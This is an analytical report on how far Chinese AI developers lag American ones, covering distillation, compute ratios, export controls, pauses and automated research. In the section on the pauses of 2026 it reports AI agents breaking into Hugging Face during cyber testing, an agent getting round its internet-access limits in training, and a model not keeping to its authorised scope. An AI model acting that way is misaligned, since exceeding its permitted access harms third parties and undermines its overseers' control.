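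Each company sees only the requests sent to its own models. The agencies therefore also want companies to share what they find, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun doing so in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Safeguards on one model can push copying towards others. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. If so, the safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu still had strong models to copy.

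### What copying does to the lag

Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but imitation alone doesn't put it ahead. Training on the leader's answers gives the follower no solutions to problems the leader can't solve. To go further, the follower needs its own reinforcement learning, better methods or more compute. It may also get slightly further by using the leader's model to grade answers, because recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. Ho also notes that a follower that has nearly caught up is better placed to overtake the leader with an invention of its own.

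Followers can't copy a model they can't use, so if a leader waits three months before selling one, they start collecting its answers three months later. They can still distil models already on sale, so the wait mainly delays them in copying the newest abilities. Only one follower has to succeed in copying the leader's model directly. CNAS points out that once a Chinese developer has trained on American outputs and released the weights, others can distil its model freely.

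The most direct evidence that copying matters would be followers slowing down when leaders make copying harder. The Business Times cites people familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai who said that stronger safeguards had slowed both companies and had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. However, these sources are anonymous. New American limits on overseas computing also took effect in the same month, so it will be hard to tell how much of any longer lag comes from the loss of copied data.

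## Does more computing power keep a leader ahead?

A leader with more computing power stays ahead, but its lead stays at a steady number of months unless its computing advantage keeps growing. On tests with a maximum score, even a growing advantage eventually makes little difference to the scores.

### How large the advantage is

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. These totals include compute for training models, running experiments and serving customers, and outsiders know much more about the training portion than about the rest.

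Researchers can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. By this measure, the gap between American and Chinese companies has grown, though not dramatically. The comparison is rough because the companies with the biggest training runs don't always have the best models, as with Grok 3. Figures for the compute used in experiments exist for only a few companies, and data on total compute budgets over time are even scarcer. Ho therefore guesses, with little confidence, that the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute hasn't changed much.

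American companies are buying more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. These sums show that the American supply of compute is growing fast, but they don't measure any AI developer's compute, since they include buildings and a great deal of capacity that the companies rent to others.

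### What compute explains

The best statistical evidence that compute decides who leads is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It compared the MMLU-Pro performance of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effect of training compute from the effects of industry-wide progress, each developer's own methods and factors specific to individual models. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

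Their estimates also show that, on any given date, having a tenth of the compute cuts the odds of a right answer by slightly more than half. If the leader scores 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute has odds of about 1.8 to 1 and scores 64%.

Methods matter much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test (after allowing for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold over the period. Industry-wide progress alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5 a year, close to the threefold figure from Ho and colleagues. Efficiency also varies between models from the same company by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, though some of that probably reflects tuning to particular tests.

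So every developer that reached a new level of capability in this period used a lot of compute, although followers can match an earlier level with much less. The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates. The data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so the study provides little evidence about developers who get ahead through reinforcement learning.

### The case for convergence

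Compute also has diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that these are steep enough for models with small budgets, which they call meek, to end up nearly as good as the best. They start from a scaling law:

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. *C* is training compute, in operations. The 1.7 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The exponent, 0.155, determines how quickly returns diminish, and at this value each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above 1.7. The 1070 scales that part of the loss.

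Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ operations at the paper's price. Each year, better hardware lets a dollar buy 1.4 times as much computation, and methods become 2.8 times as efficient. Both developers benefit, so even the one that keeps its budget at $1,000 gains 3.9-fold a year in effective compute. The leader also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

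After ten years the leader is spending $338 million. Its effective compute is 2.9 × 10³¹ operations, against 8.6 × 10²⁵ for the $1,000 developer. The scaling law then gives these losses:

- $1,000 developer: 1070 × (8.6 × 10²⁵)^(−0.155) + 1.7 = 1.80
- leader: 1070 × (2.9 × 10³¹)^(−0.155) + 1.7 = 1.71

The difference in loss is 0.09. In year three, when the leader was spending only 46 times as much as its rival, the losses were 2.15 and 1.95, a difference of 0.20. The leader's advantage in loss peaks after about three years and four months and then shrinks, however fast its budget grows.

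This result holds up fairly well within the model. An older scaling law with a much smaller exponent delays the peak to about ten years but doesn't remove it. If the leader's spending stops growing after five years, the difference in loss hardly changes.

Gundlach and colleagues call the real-world evidence inconclusive. The best models sold at a fixed low price have quickly approached the overall leaders on MMLU-Pro. But this measures what customers can afford to run, and the cost of running models has fallen faster than the cost of training them. Model size is the closest available stand-in for training budget, and the gap between models of a fixed size and the leaders seems constant or growing.

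They also accept that the scaling law describes only how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning can teach a model things the text doesn't contain. Small differences in loss can also hide large differences in ability. Sums make up a tiny share of all writing, for instance, but a model has to learn arithmetic to predict them.

The lag grows by almost half a year every year, even while the losses converge. The $1,000 model is 1.4 years behind the leader in year three and 4.8 years behind in year ten, when it has only just reached the loss that the leader had after 5.2 years.

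### Whether the gap closes depends on the measure

A year after the convergence paper, its three authors all helped write *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which limits the earlier paper's conclusion. It proves that the performance gap between a fixed budget and a growing one must close on any measure with a maximum, for the same reason that followers eventually catch up at reading handwritten digits.

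On most measures without a maximum, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and few measures rise that slowly. The ECI, for example, rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. In the example above, the logarithms of the two developers' effective compute follow straight lines with different slopes, so the gap in their ECI scores would widen forever. The same two models' scores would converge on the percentage tests that make up the index.

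The length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate also has no maximum. If a task consists of many steps and a single mistake means failure, halving the error rate per step doubles the length the model can complete. The error rate is roughly proportional to the loss above the floor. Halving that loss takes nearly 90 times as much effective compute, which the leader gains in 1.7 years and the $1,000 developer in 3.3 years.

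The table follows the two developers on the assumption that both begin with one-minute tasks.

| Year | Leader's budget | Difference in loss | Task length, $1,000 model | Task length, leader | Lag of the $1,000 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $581,000 | 0.18 | 2.9 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 2.4 years |
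| 10 | $338 million | 0.09 | 8.3 minutes | 1 hour | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $196 billion | 0.03 | 24 minutes | 7.7 hours | 7.2 years |

(Nobody could continue this for long. By year 20 the leader's budget would exceed $100 trillion.)

Real task lengths have grown much faster than this. METR, an organisation that measures them, found a doubling time of about seven months. Fogelson and colleagues repeat the comparison with that trend, starting both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023. With their published constants, the leader completes 96% of one-hour tasks in March 2028 and the fixed-budget model completes 69%. Five years later, both complete at least 97%. Over those five years, the leader's task length rises from 37 hours to more than 14,000, and the other model's rises from under three hours to 67. The same trend therefore narrows the gap on one-hour tasks and widens the gap in task length.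 Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts, and it is hard to say what a 14,000-hour task would be.

The right measure of a model's usefulness depends on the work. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's output every few hours and wants it to be correct. Once the agent is almost always right, a better model is worth little to her, so percentage scores are a good guide to its usefulness. The other wants to hand over projects that are as long as possible and gains from every improvement, so task length is a good guide for that engineer.

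In contests, only relative strength counts. A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, so extra compute doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, but it can still decide a match between two chess programs. Relative strength also matters when a contract goes to whichever model is best, and to some extent when attackers and defenders compete over computer networks. For some dangerous abilities, absolute strength matters instead. If a model becomes a serious threat once it can reliably guide a novice through a certain procedure, then a follower's model that reaches that point is a serious threat no matter how far ahead the leader is.

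Loss is the least useful of these measures because it doesn't correspond to any job. The convergence model therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. Cheap models eventually become good enough for work with a fixed standard, but a leader whose budget grows faster can keep pulling further ahead on long, independent work, which the leading companies increasingly sell. Fogelson and colleagues suggest watching how revenue rises with compute, since revenue reflects what customers value.

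### Inventions that need a lot of compute

So far both developers have gained equally from better methods. A second objection to convergence is that the most valuable methods are hard to find without a lot of compute, and they save the most compute at large scale.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reviewed well-known inventions and estimated how much each one reduces the compute needed for training. The Transformer reduces it by a factor of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a model for each token, reduce it by a factor of 7 to 11. Both work best in large models. Inventions that help at any size, such as layer normalisation (which keeps a model's internal numbers in a stable range), typically reduce it by less than a factor of two.

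The University of Chicago researchers then added several inventions to small versions of GPT-2. In the table, a value above 1 means the change saved compute, and a value below 1 means it wasted compute.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
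| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two forms of attention, which simplify how a model relates words to each other, harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. That fits the theory, but neither saved any compute at either size, so the benefit at large scale is still an extrapolation. The inventions that supposedly help equally at any size also lost much of their value in the larger model. The experiment tested only two sizes, both tiny, so it can't show whether that decline continues in larger models.

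Better evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the source of the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending their results to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, both of which save more at larger scale. A developer with only 10¹⁶ operations would have seen about a 20-fold gain in efficiency, less than it gained from cheaper hardware.

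Today's followers all use Transformers too, so this history handicaps them less than it might seem. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern Transformer with one built to an early recipe and found that both improved with scale at almost the same rate, so the later changes they tested gave large developers no special advantage. Ho and colleagues had earlier searched their data on published models for gains that increase with scale and found the effect negligible.

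A new invention on the scale of the Transformer could still favour the leader. In the ECI's equation, *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, better methods normally raise *b*, which helps every developer equally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers the possibility that they raise *k* instead. The score gap between two developers with the same methods is *k* times the logarithm of their compute ratio, so a higher *k* would widen the gap even if the ratio stayed the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until a developer has enough compute to exploit it, so a follower that copied it immediately would still have to wait until it had enough chips.

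Large budgets may also help a company find these inventions. Henry Josephson, who worked on the Chicago study, argues in an article for Epoch AI that when a method looks useless in a small model, only someone who can afford to try it in a larger one can recognise its value. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though they run fewer experiments at full scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

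That reply is convincing for university researchers but less so for the main Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 2,000 chips running for two months, so it can run experiments on a few hundred. V3 also used a mixture-of-experts design, one of the methods that supposedly favour the largest developers, and it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with an eleventh of the chip-hours. A leader can still test more ideas, but once its followers know about an idea, they can try it at a meaningful scale.

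### If the ratio grows

In the base example, the follower's shortfall shrinks 15-fold a year, and a leader with ten times the compute is about ten months ahead. With 30 times the compute, the lag would be ln 30 / ln 15 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. Every tripling of the ratio adds about five months, so a leader with 90 times the compute would be about 20 months ahead.

If the ratio rose to 30 and stayed there, followers would settle at 15 months behind. If it tripled every year, each year's leading model would take five months longer to match than the previous year's, and after three years the lag would be more than two years.

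That would require the leader's training compute to grow 15-fold a year while the follower's grew fivefold, which is hardly plausible. The ratio could grow more easily if followers slowed down. If the leader's compute keeps growing fivefold a year but the follower's grows only 2.5-fold, the ratio doubles every year, and the follower also takes longer to close any given shortfall. The lag then starts at 14 months instead of ten and lengthens by four months a year. Export controls aim to slow followers, and the formula suggests that this can lengthen the lag more than if the leader raised the ratio by the same amount through faster spending.

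The steady lag since early 2025 fits Ho's guess that the overall ratio has changed little, but a guess is only weak support. If the ratio starts to grow, the change should be clearer in measures without a maximum, such as task length, than in percentage scores.

American spending may well accelerate. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). But five of the largest technology companies already spend more than their operations bring in, and PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers surveyed in November expected at least one big cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. If such cuts made leaders' compute grow more slowly than followers', the ratio between the two would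 fall and the lag would shorten.

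## What do export controls and voluntary pauses do to the lag?

Export controls lengthen the lag by slowing followers, and voluntary pauses shorten it by slowing leaders. The pauses of 2026 were too brief to change the lag much. The American limits on overseas computing that took effect in November could add several months to the lag of the most exposed Chinese companies, but the evidence so far is mostly forecasts from unnamed people.

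### Why Chinese companies could rent American chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the country had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (quoted in Mondaq, *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022).

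A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, tightened them. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it extended them to weaker chips and required licences for exports to 43 countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from importing through third countries. The 2023 rules also covered chips sent anywhere else "for an entity" based in China.

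Those rules didn't expressly mention renting. A Chinese company could train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the seller ships nothing to the user. Demand for advanced chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers.

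The United States then loosened some controls and moved to tighten others. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to require licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also warned that training models for Chinese companies in rented data centres could be a sign of military use (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026).

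That same month, BIS made it easier to sell some chips to China directly. It now considers sales case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, with a TPP of about 16,000, meets both conditions. The text in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of those to American customers, and requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment.

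### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes its stated aim, which is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology". A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) "to or for" companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. This threshold equals 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP each.

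The rule treats data centres that share work over a network as one. It also applies when a customer from a third country trains a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre's operator won't disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use.

Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule too. If a data centre later starts selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, its operator needs a licence from BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to comply. BIS guidance issued on 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027 and promises case-by-case review, the American broadcaster VOA reports. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied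 for it.

A separate rule now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The effect of these controls depends on how many licences BIS grants, because none of them is a ban. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

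The legal basis is also disputed. BIS maintains that some renting has been illegal since 2023, for example where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. WilmerHale thinks the rule appears to claim new powers, and notes that BIS had supported the bill in Congress, apparently because it believed it needed those powers. An operator that BIS refused a licence could make the same argument in court.

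### What 750 chips can train

The threshold allows useful experiments but not the training of a flagship model. At 16-bit precision, 750 H100s can perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, it would take more than seven months to train Kimi K2.5, which used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and seven years to train GPT-5, which used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Lower precision could roughly halve both times.

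AnJie Broad finds the text unclear on whether the 12 million TPP limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's restricted customers combined. If it applies to each customer, a developer could rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. This would work for running experiments and serving its own users, which divide easily into separate jobs. It wouldn't help much with training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connected sites count as one data centre.

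### The reported delays

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but hadn't done so by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the new computing limits could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

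Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on, mostly overseas. Another unnamed source told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. These are forecasts, and the one for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, which hasn't happened.

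The dates suggest that lost computing power explains little of GLM-5.5's initial delay. Z.ai had planned the release for the month the rule took effect, and existing suppliers have until February to get licences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation takes effect sooner because it interferes with post-training, the final stage that developers repeat for each interim release. Limits on remote computing mainly affect the long pre-training runs behind new flagship models, so their effect should come later.

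Some computing deals fell through quickly. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million agreement to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of surplus computing capacity in the region, which suggests data centres were losing Chinese customers well before the February deadline.

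If Moonshot took 12 months between releases, the effect on its lag would depend on how much each release improved. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due in January 2027. If K4 arrived in July 2027 with the abilities it would have had in January, Moonshot's lag would be six months longer. Moonshot could reduce that increase by using the extra time to improve the model. But if every later release also took twice as long and improved by only the usual amount, Moonshot would make six months' progress a year, and its lag would grow by six months every year.

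China's overall lag would probably grow less than Moonshot's. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on Nvidia chips overseas, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If Moonshot slows down, one of those developers could replace it as China's leader.

### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

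Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200.

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4-bit precision | 2 petaflops | 35 petaflops (50 when running models) | 17.5 to 25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory speed | 4 TB a second | 19.2 to 22 TB a second | about 5 times |
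| Connection to other chips | 2 TB a second | 2.6 TB a second | 1.3 times |

Matching the combined peak speed of 10,000 Nvidia chips would take 175,000 of Huawei's. Huawei comes closest to Nvidia on the connections between chips, which matter most when a developer tries to make up for weak chips by using many.

The new Huawei chip is also slower than Nvidia's older H100. It performs 1 petaflop at 8-bit precision, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, half that of the H100. A Chinese company that got a licence to import H100s under the January rule would therefore have faster chips than Huawei's next one.

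Supply is at least as serious a problem as speed, because China can make up for slow chips by using more of them only if factories can produce enough. Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training. The source close to Moonshot told Reuters that computing capacity in China couldn't replace what the company rents abroad, although Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting Huawei's chips in other countries is also risky, since BIS warned in 2025 that using them anywhere "risks violating" American rules.

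Developers also have to rewrite their software. DeepSeek is moving its code from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to CANN, Huawei's open-source equivalent. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through long training runs. Chan expects companies that have already adapted to have a head start. He thinks the performance gap with the United States will widen in the near term, but that the switch could leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

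### Why some analysts doubt the controls

Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence argued in October that Chinese progress "casts further doubt on the long-term sustainability of US technological supremacy in AI", according to The Business Times. He attributes that progress to growing expertise and skill at adapting models to domestic hardware. His main evidence is the 3% score gap on LiveBench, which is a poor guide to the lag.

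The steady lag since early 2025 is better evidence for his view, because Chinese companies kept pace through years of controls. But they could rent restricted chips for most of that time. Their record shows that limiting only imports didn't hold them back for long, and it is much weaker evidence about limits that also cover renting.

Scarcity may also push developers to find more efficient methods. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company claims performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion. A follower that lost two-thirds of its compute would make up the whole loss if it had a design that needed a third as much compute, but only until American companies copied the design.

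Renting elsewhere looks like a weaker answer, because the 12-million threshold applies worldwide. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe, where most countries' data centres can still import chips without the licence now required in South-east Asia. But a European data centre that supplied enough computing power to train Kimi K4 would need a licence for that use, just as a Malaysian one would.

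Even a temporary compute shortage could have a lasting effect on the lag. Suppose a follower's compute stops growing for a year while the leader's grows fivefold, as in the base example of the lag formula. The leader's advantage rises from 10 to 50, and the lag becomes ln 50 / ln 15 = 1.44 years, or about 17 months instead of ten. The lag stays that long after the follower's compute starts growing again, unless it then grows faster than the leader's. Tom's Hardware considers a nine-month lag possible, while Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated three to six months in September. Nine months is plausible if K4 and GLM-5.5 arrive several months late, but it would be too low if Chinese computing power stopped growing for a year.

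### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers slowed their own work during the same months. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations.

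OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, 2026). Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

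These interruptions had little visible effect on the lag. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the public probably waited only a month or two longer than planned for a better model. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, even a complete two-week stop would set a developer back by about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in any model's score.

### How a pause uses up a lead

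If a leader stops completely and its followers carry on as before, its lead shrinks by a month for every month it pauses. A leader six months ahead that pauses for three months ends up three months ahead. The loss is smaller if the pause also slows the followers. Those that depend on copying the leader have nothing new to copy. If they advance at half speed during the three months, the leader loses only a month and a half.

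A delayed release differs from a halt in training. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public frontier did not advance, but the company kept what it had learned from building the model, and competitors could not collect the model's answers. A delayed release therefore shrinks the lead that customers can see more than the lead inside the company.

A pause in training may also do less lasting damage than a shortage of chips. In the lag formula, a leader that stops training for three months but keeps installing chips still has ten times the follower's compute when it resumes, so its next model restores the ten-month lag. But the formula assumes that everyone shares new methods. A real leader would also lose what it would have learned from experiments during the pause, and it would lose much more if it stopped buying chips.

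A leader could pause for at most the length of the forward-looking lag before a follower caught up, and scaling01 estimated that lag at 8.6 to 11 months for Claude Mythos Preview. A leader that paused for that long would have no lead left to deal with any problem it discovered at the end.

### The argument over pacing

The usual objection to a pause is that rivals keep going. A single company's nearest rivals are other American companies. The median stay at the top of the ECI was about seven weeks, so if one company pauses for two months, another will probably overtake it. Customers then switch to the competitor's model, and the frontier advances almost as fast as before. For the United States as a whole, the rival is China, and David Sacks claims that every month counts, which would rule out even a short pause.

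Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) tries to answer both objections by making restraint collective. It proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that. But evaluators alone don't slow anyone down. Coordination is harder, because each company has a reason to continue while the others wait.

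Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that democracies can use part of their lead to work on safety. On this view, a lead is valuable partly because it gives developers time to test models and fix faults. Export controls could give them more time. If the controls added three months to China's lag, American companies could pause together for three months and be no worse off against China than before.

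The timing of that bargain is a problem, because a pause shortens the lead immediately, while the loss of overseas computing should mainly affect Chinese models due in 2027. BIS could still soften that loss by granting licences. A government that wanted to be sure of its lead would have to wait for evidence that the controls were working before it used any of the time they had gained. It would also need to decide how much of a lead to keep.

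## Would automated AI research turn a short lead into a large one?

Automated AI research could turn a six-month lead into a gap worth years of progress at today's pace, even if the lag stayed at six months. That would happen only if the leader's research sped up a great deal and followers got the same speed-up months later. AI systems already do much of the research work at Anthropic, but the best available estimate is that their help isn't yet enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

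### The same lag, a larger gap

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower and both improve at the same steady pace. The leader then builds a system that makes its progress ten times faster. How much the lag changes depends on when the follower gets the same speed-up.

In the simplest case, the leader starts advancing ten times faster, and the follower does the same when it reaches that level six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace, so the gap grows from six months of old-pace progress to five years. Both then advance at the faster pace, and the follower stays six months behind. On the ECI, where the frontier has gained 14 points a year, the gap would grow from 7 points to 70, almost three times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

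If the follower never speeds up, the lag itself grows. After 16 months, the follower has made 16 months of progress. The first six months brought it to the level where the leader's speed-up began, and the leader covered the other ten months of progress in one month. The follower is therefore 15 months behind, and its lag grows by another nine months every ten months.

The follower does better if it can use the leader's system. Suppose the leader starts selling the system after two months and the follower gets the full benefit at once. The follower would have needed another four months at its old pace to reach the level where the leader sped up, but it now needs 12 days, so its lag settles at 2.4 months.

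| When the follower speeds up | Lag after 16 months | Gap after 16 months, in progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| When the leader sells its system (month 2) | 2.4 months | 2 years |
| When it reaches the same level (month 6) | 6 months | 5 years |
| Never | 15 months | 12.5 years |

A leader in this position would have a strong reason not to sell the system.

### When progress feeds on itself

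The speed-up in this example happens once. Some researchers instead expect a feedback loop, in which better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which such a loop leads to superintelligence by 2027.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Tom Davidson co-wrote, examines whether the loop could keep going on a fixed stock of chips. It starts with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers, because researchers find the easy ideas first, but there are also more AI researchers to write them.

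| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (steep case) | Time | Papers needed (mild case) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In the steep case, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress eventually stalls. In the mild case, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the model produces infinitely many doublings in eight months. Real progress would reach some physical limit first.

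The dividing line is a doubling in the number of papers. Forethought expresses it with a variable, *r*, which is how many times the software doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, with twice as many AI researchers to do it:

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{\frac{1}{r} - 1}$$

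If *r* is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates without any new hardware. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down.

The value of *r* also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose the first doubling takes a month, and a follower with the same amount of hardware starts six months after the leader. The table shows how many times better the leader's software would be, according to the formula.

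| Months since the leader started | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 times | 64 times | Leader already at the limit |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 64 times | Both at the limit |
| 24 | 1.8 times | 64 times | Both at the limit |

The follower stays six months behind the leader in every case until one of them reaches a limit. With *r* at 0.7, the leader's advantage is large at first but shrinks quickly, because the follower is still making easy discoveries while the leader is slowed by hard ones. With *r* at 3, the leader's doublings take less than three months in total, so it reaches the limit before the follower starts. The follower reaches it less than nine months after the leader began, unless the leader has used its advantage to prevent that.

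Forethought's best estimate of *r* comes mainly from the history of software efficiency. For image recognition software, Epoch AI found a value of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought thinks the figure for AI in general may be between 1 and 4, since efficiency measures miss some improvements. But because researchers made that progress while their computing power was also growing, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. It is therefore unclear whether progress would speed up or slow down.

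### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a company doesn't have the chips to test more ideas, a million extra automated researchers may not help it much.

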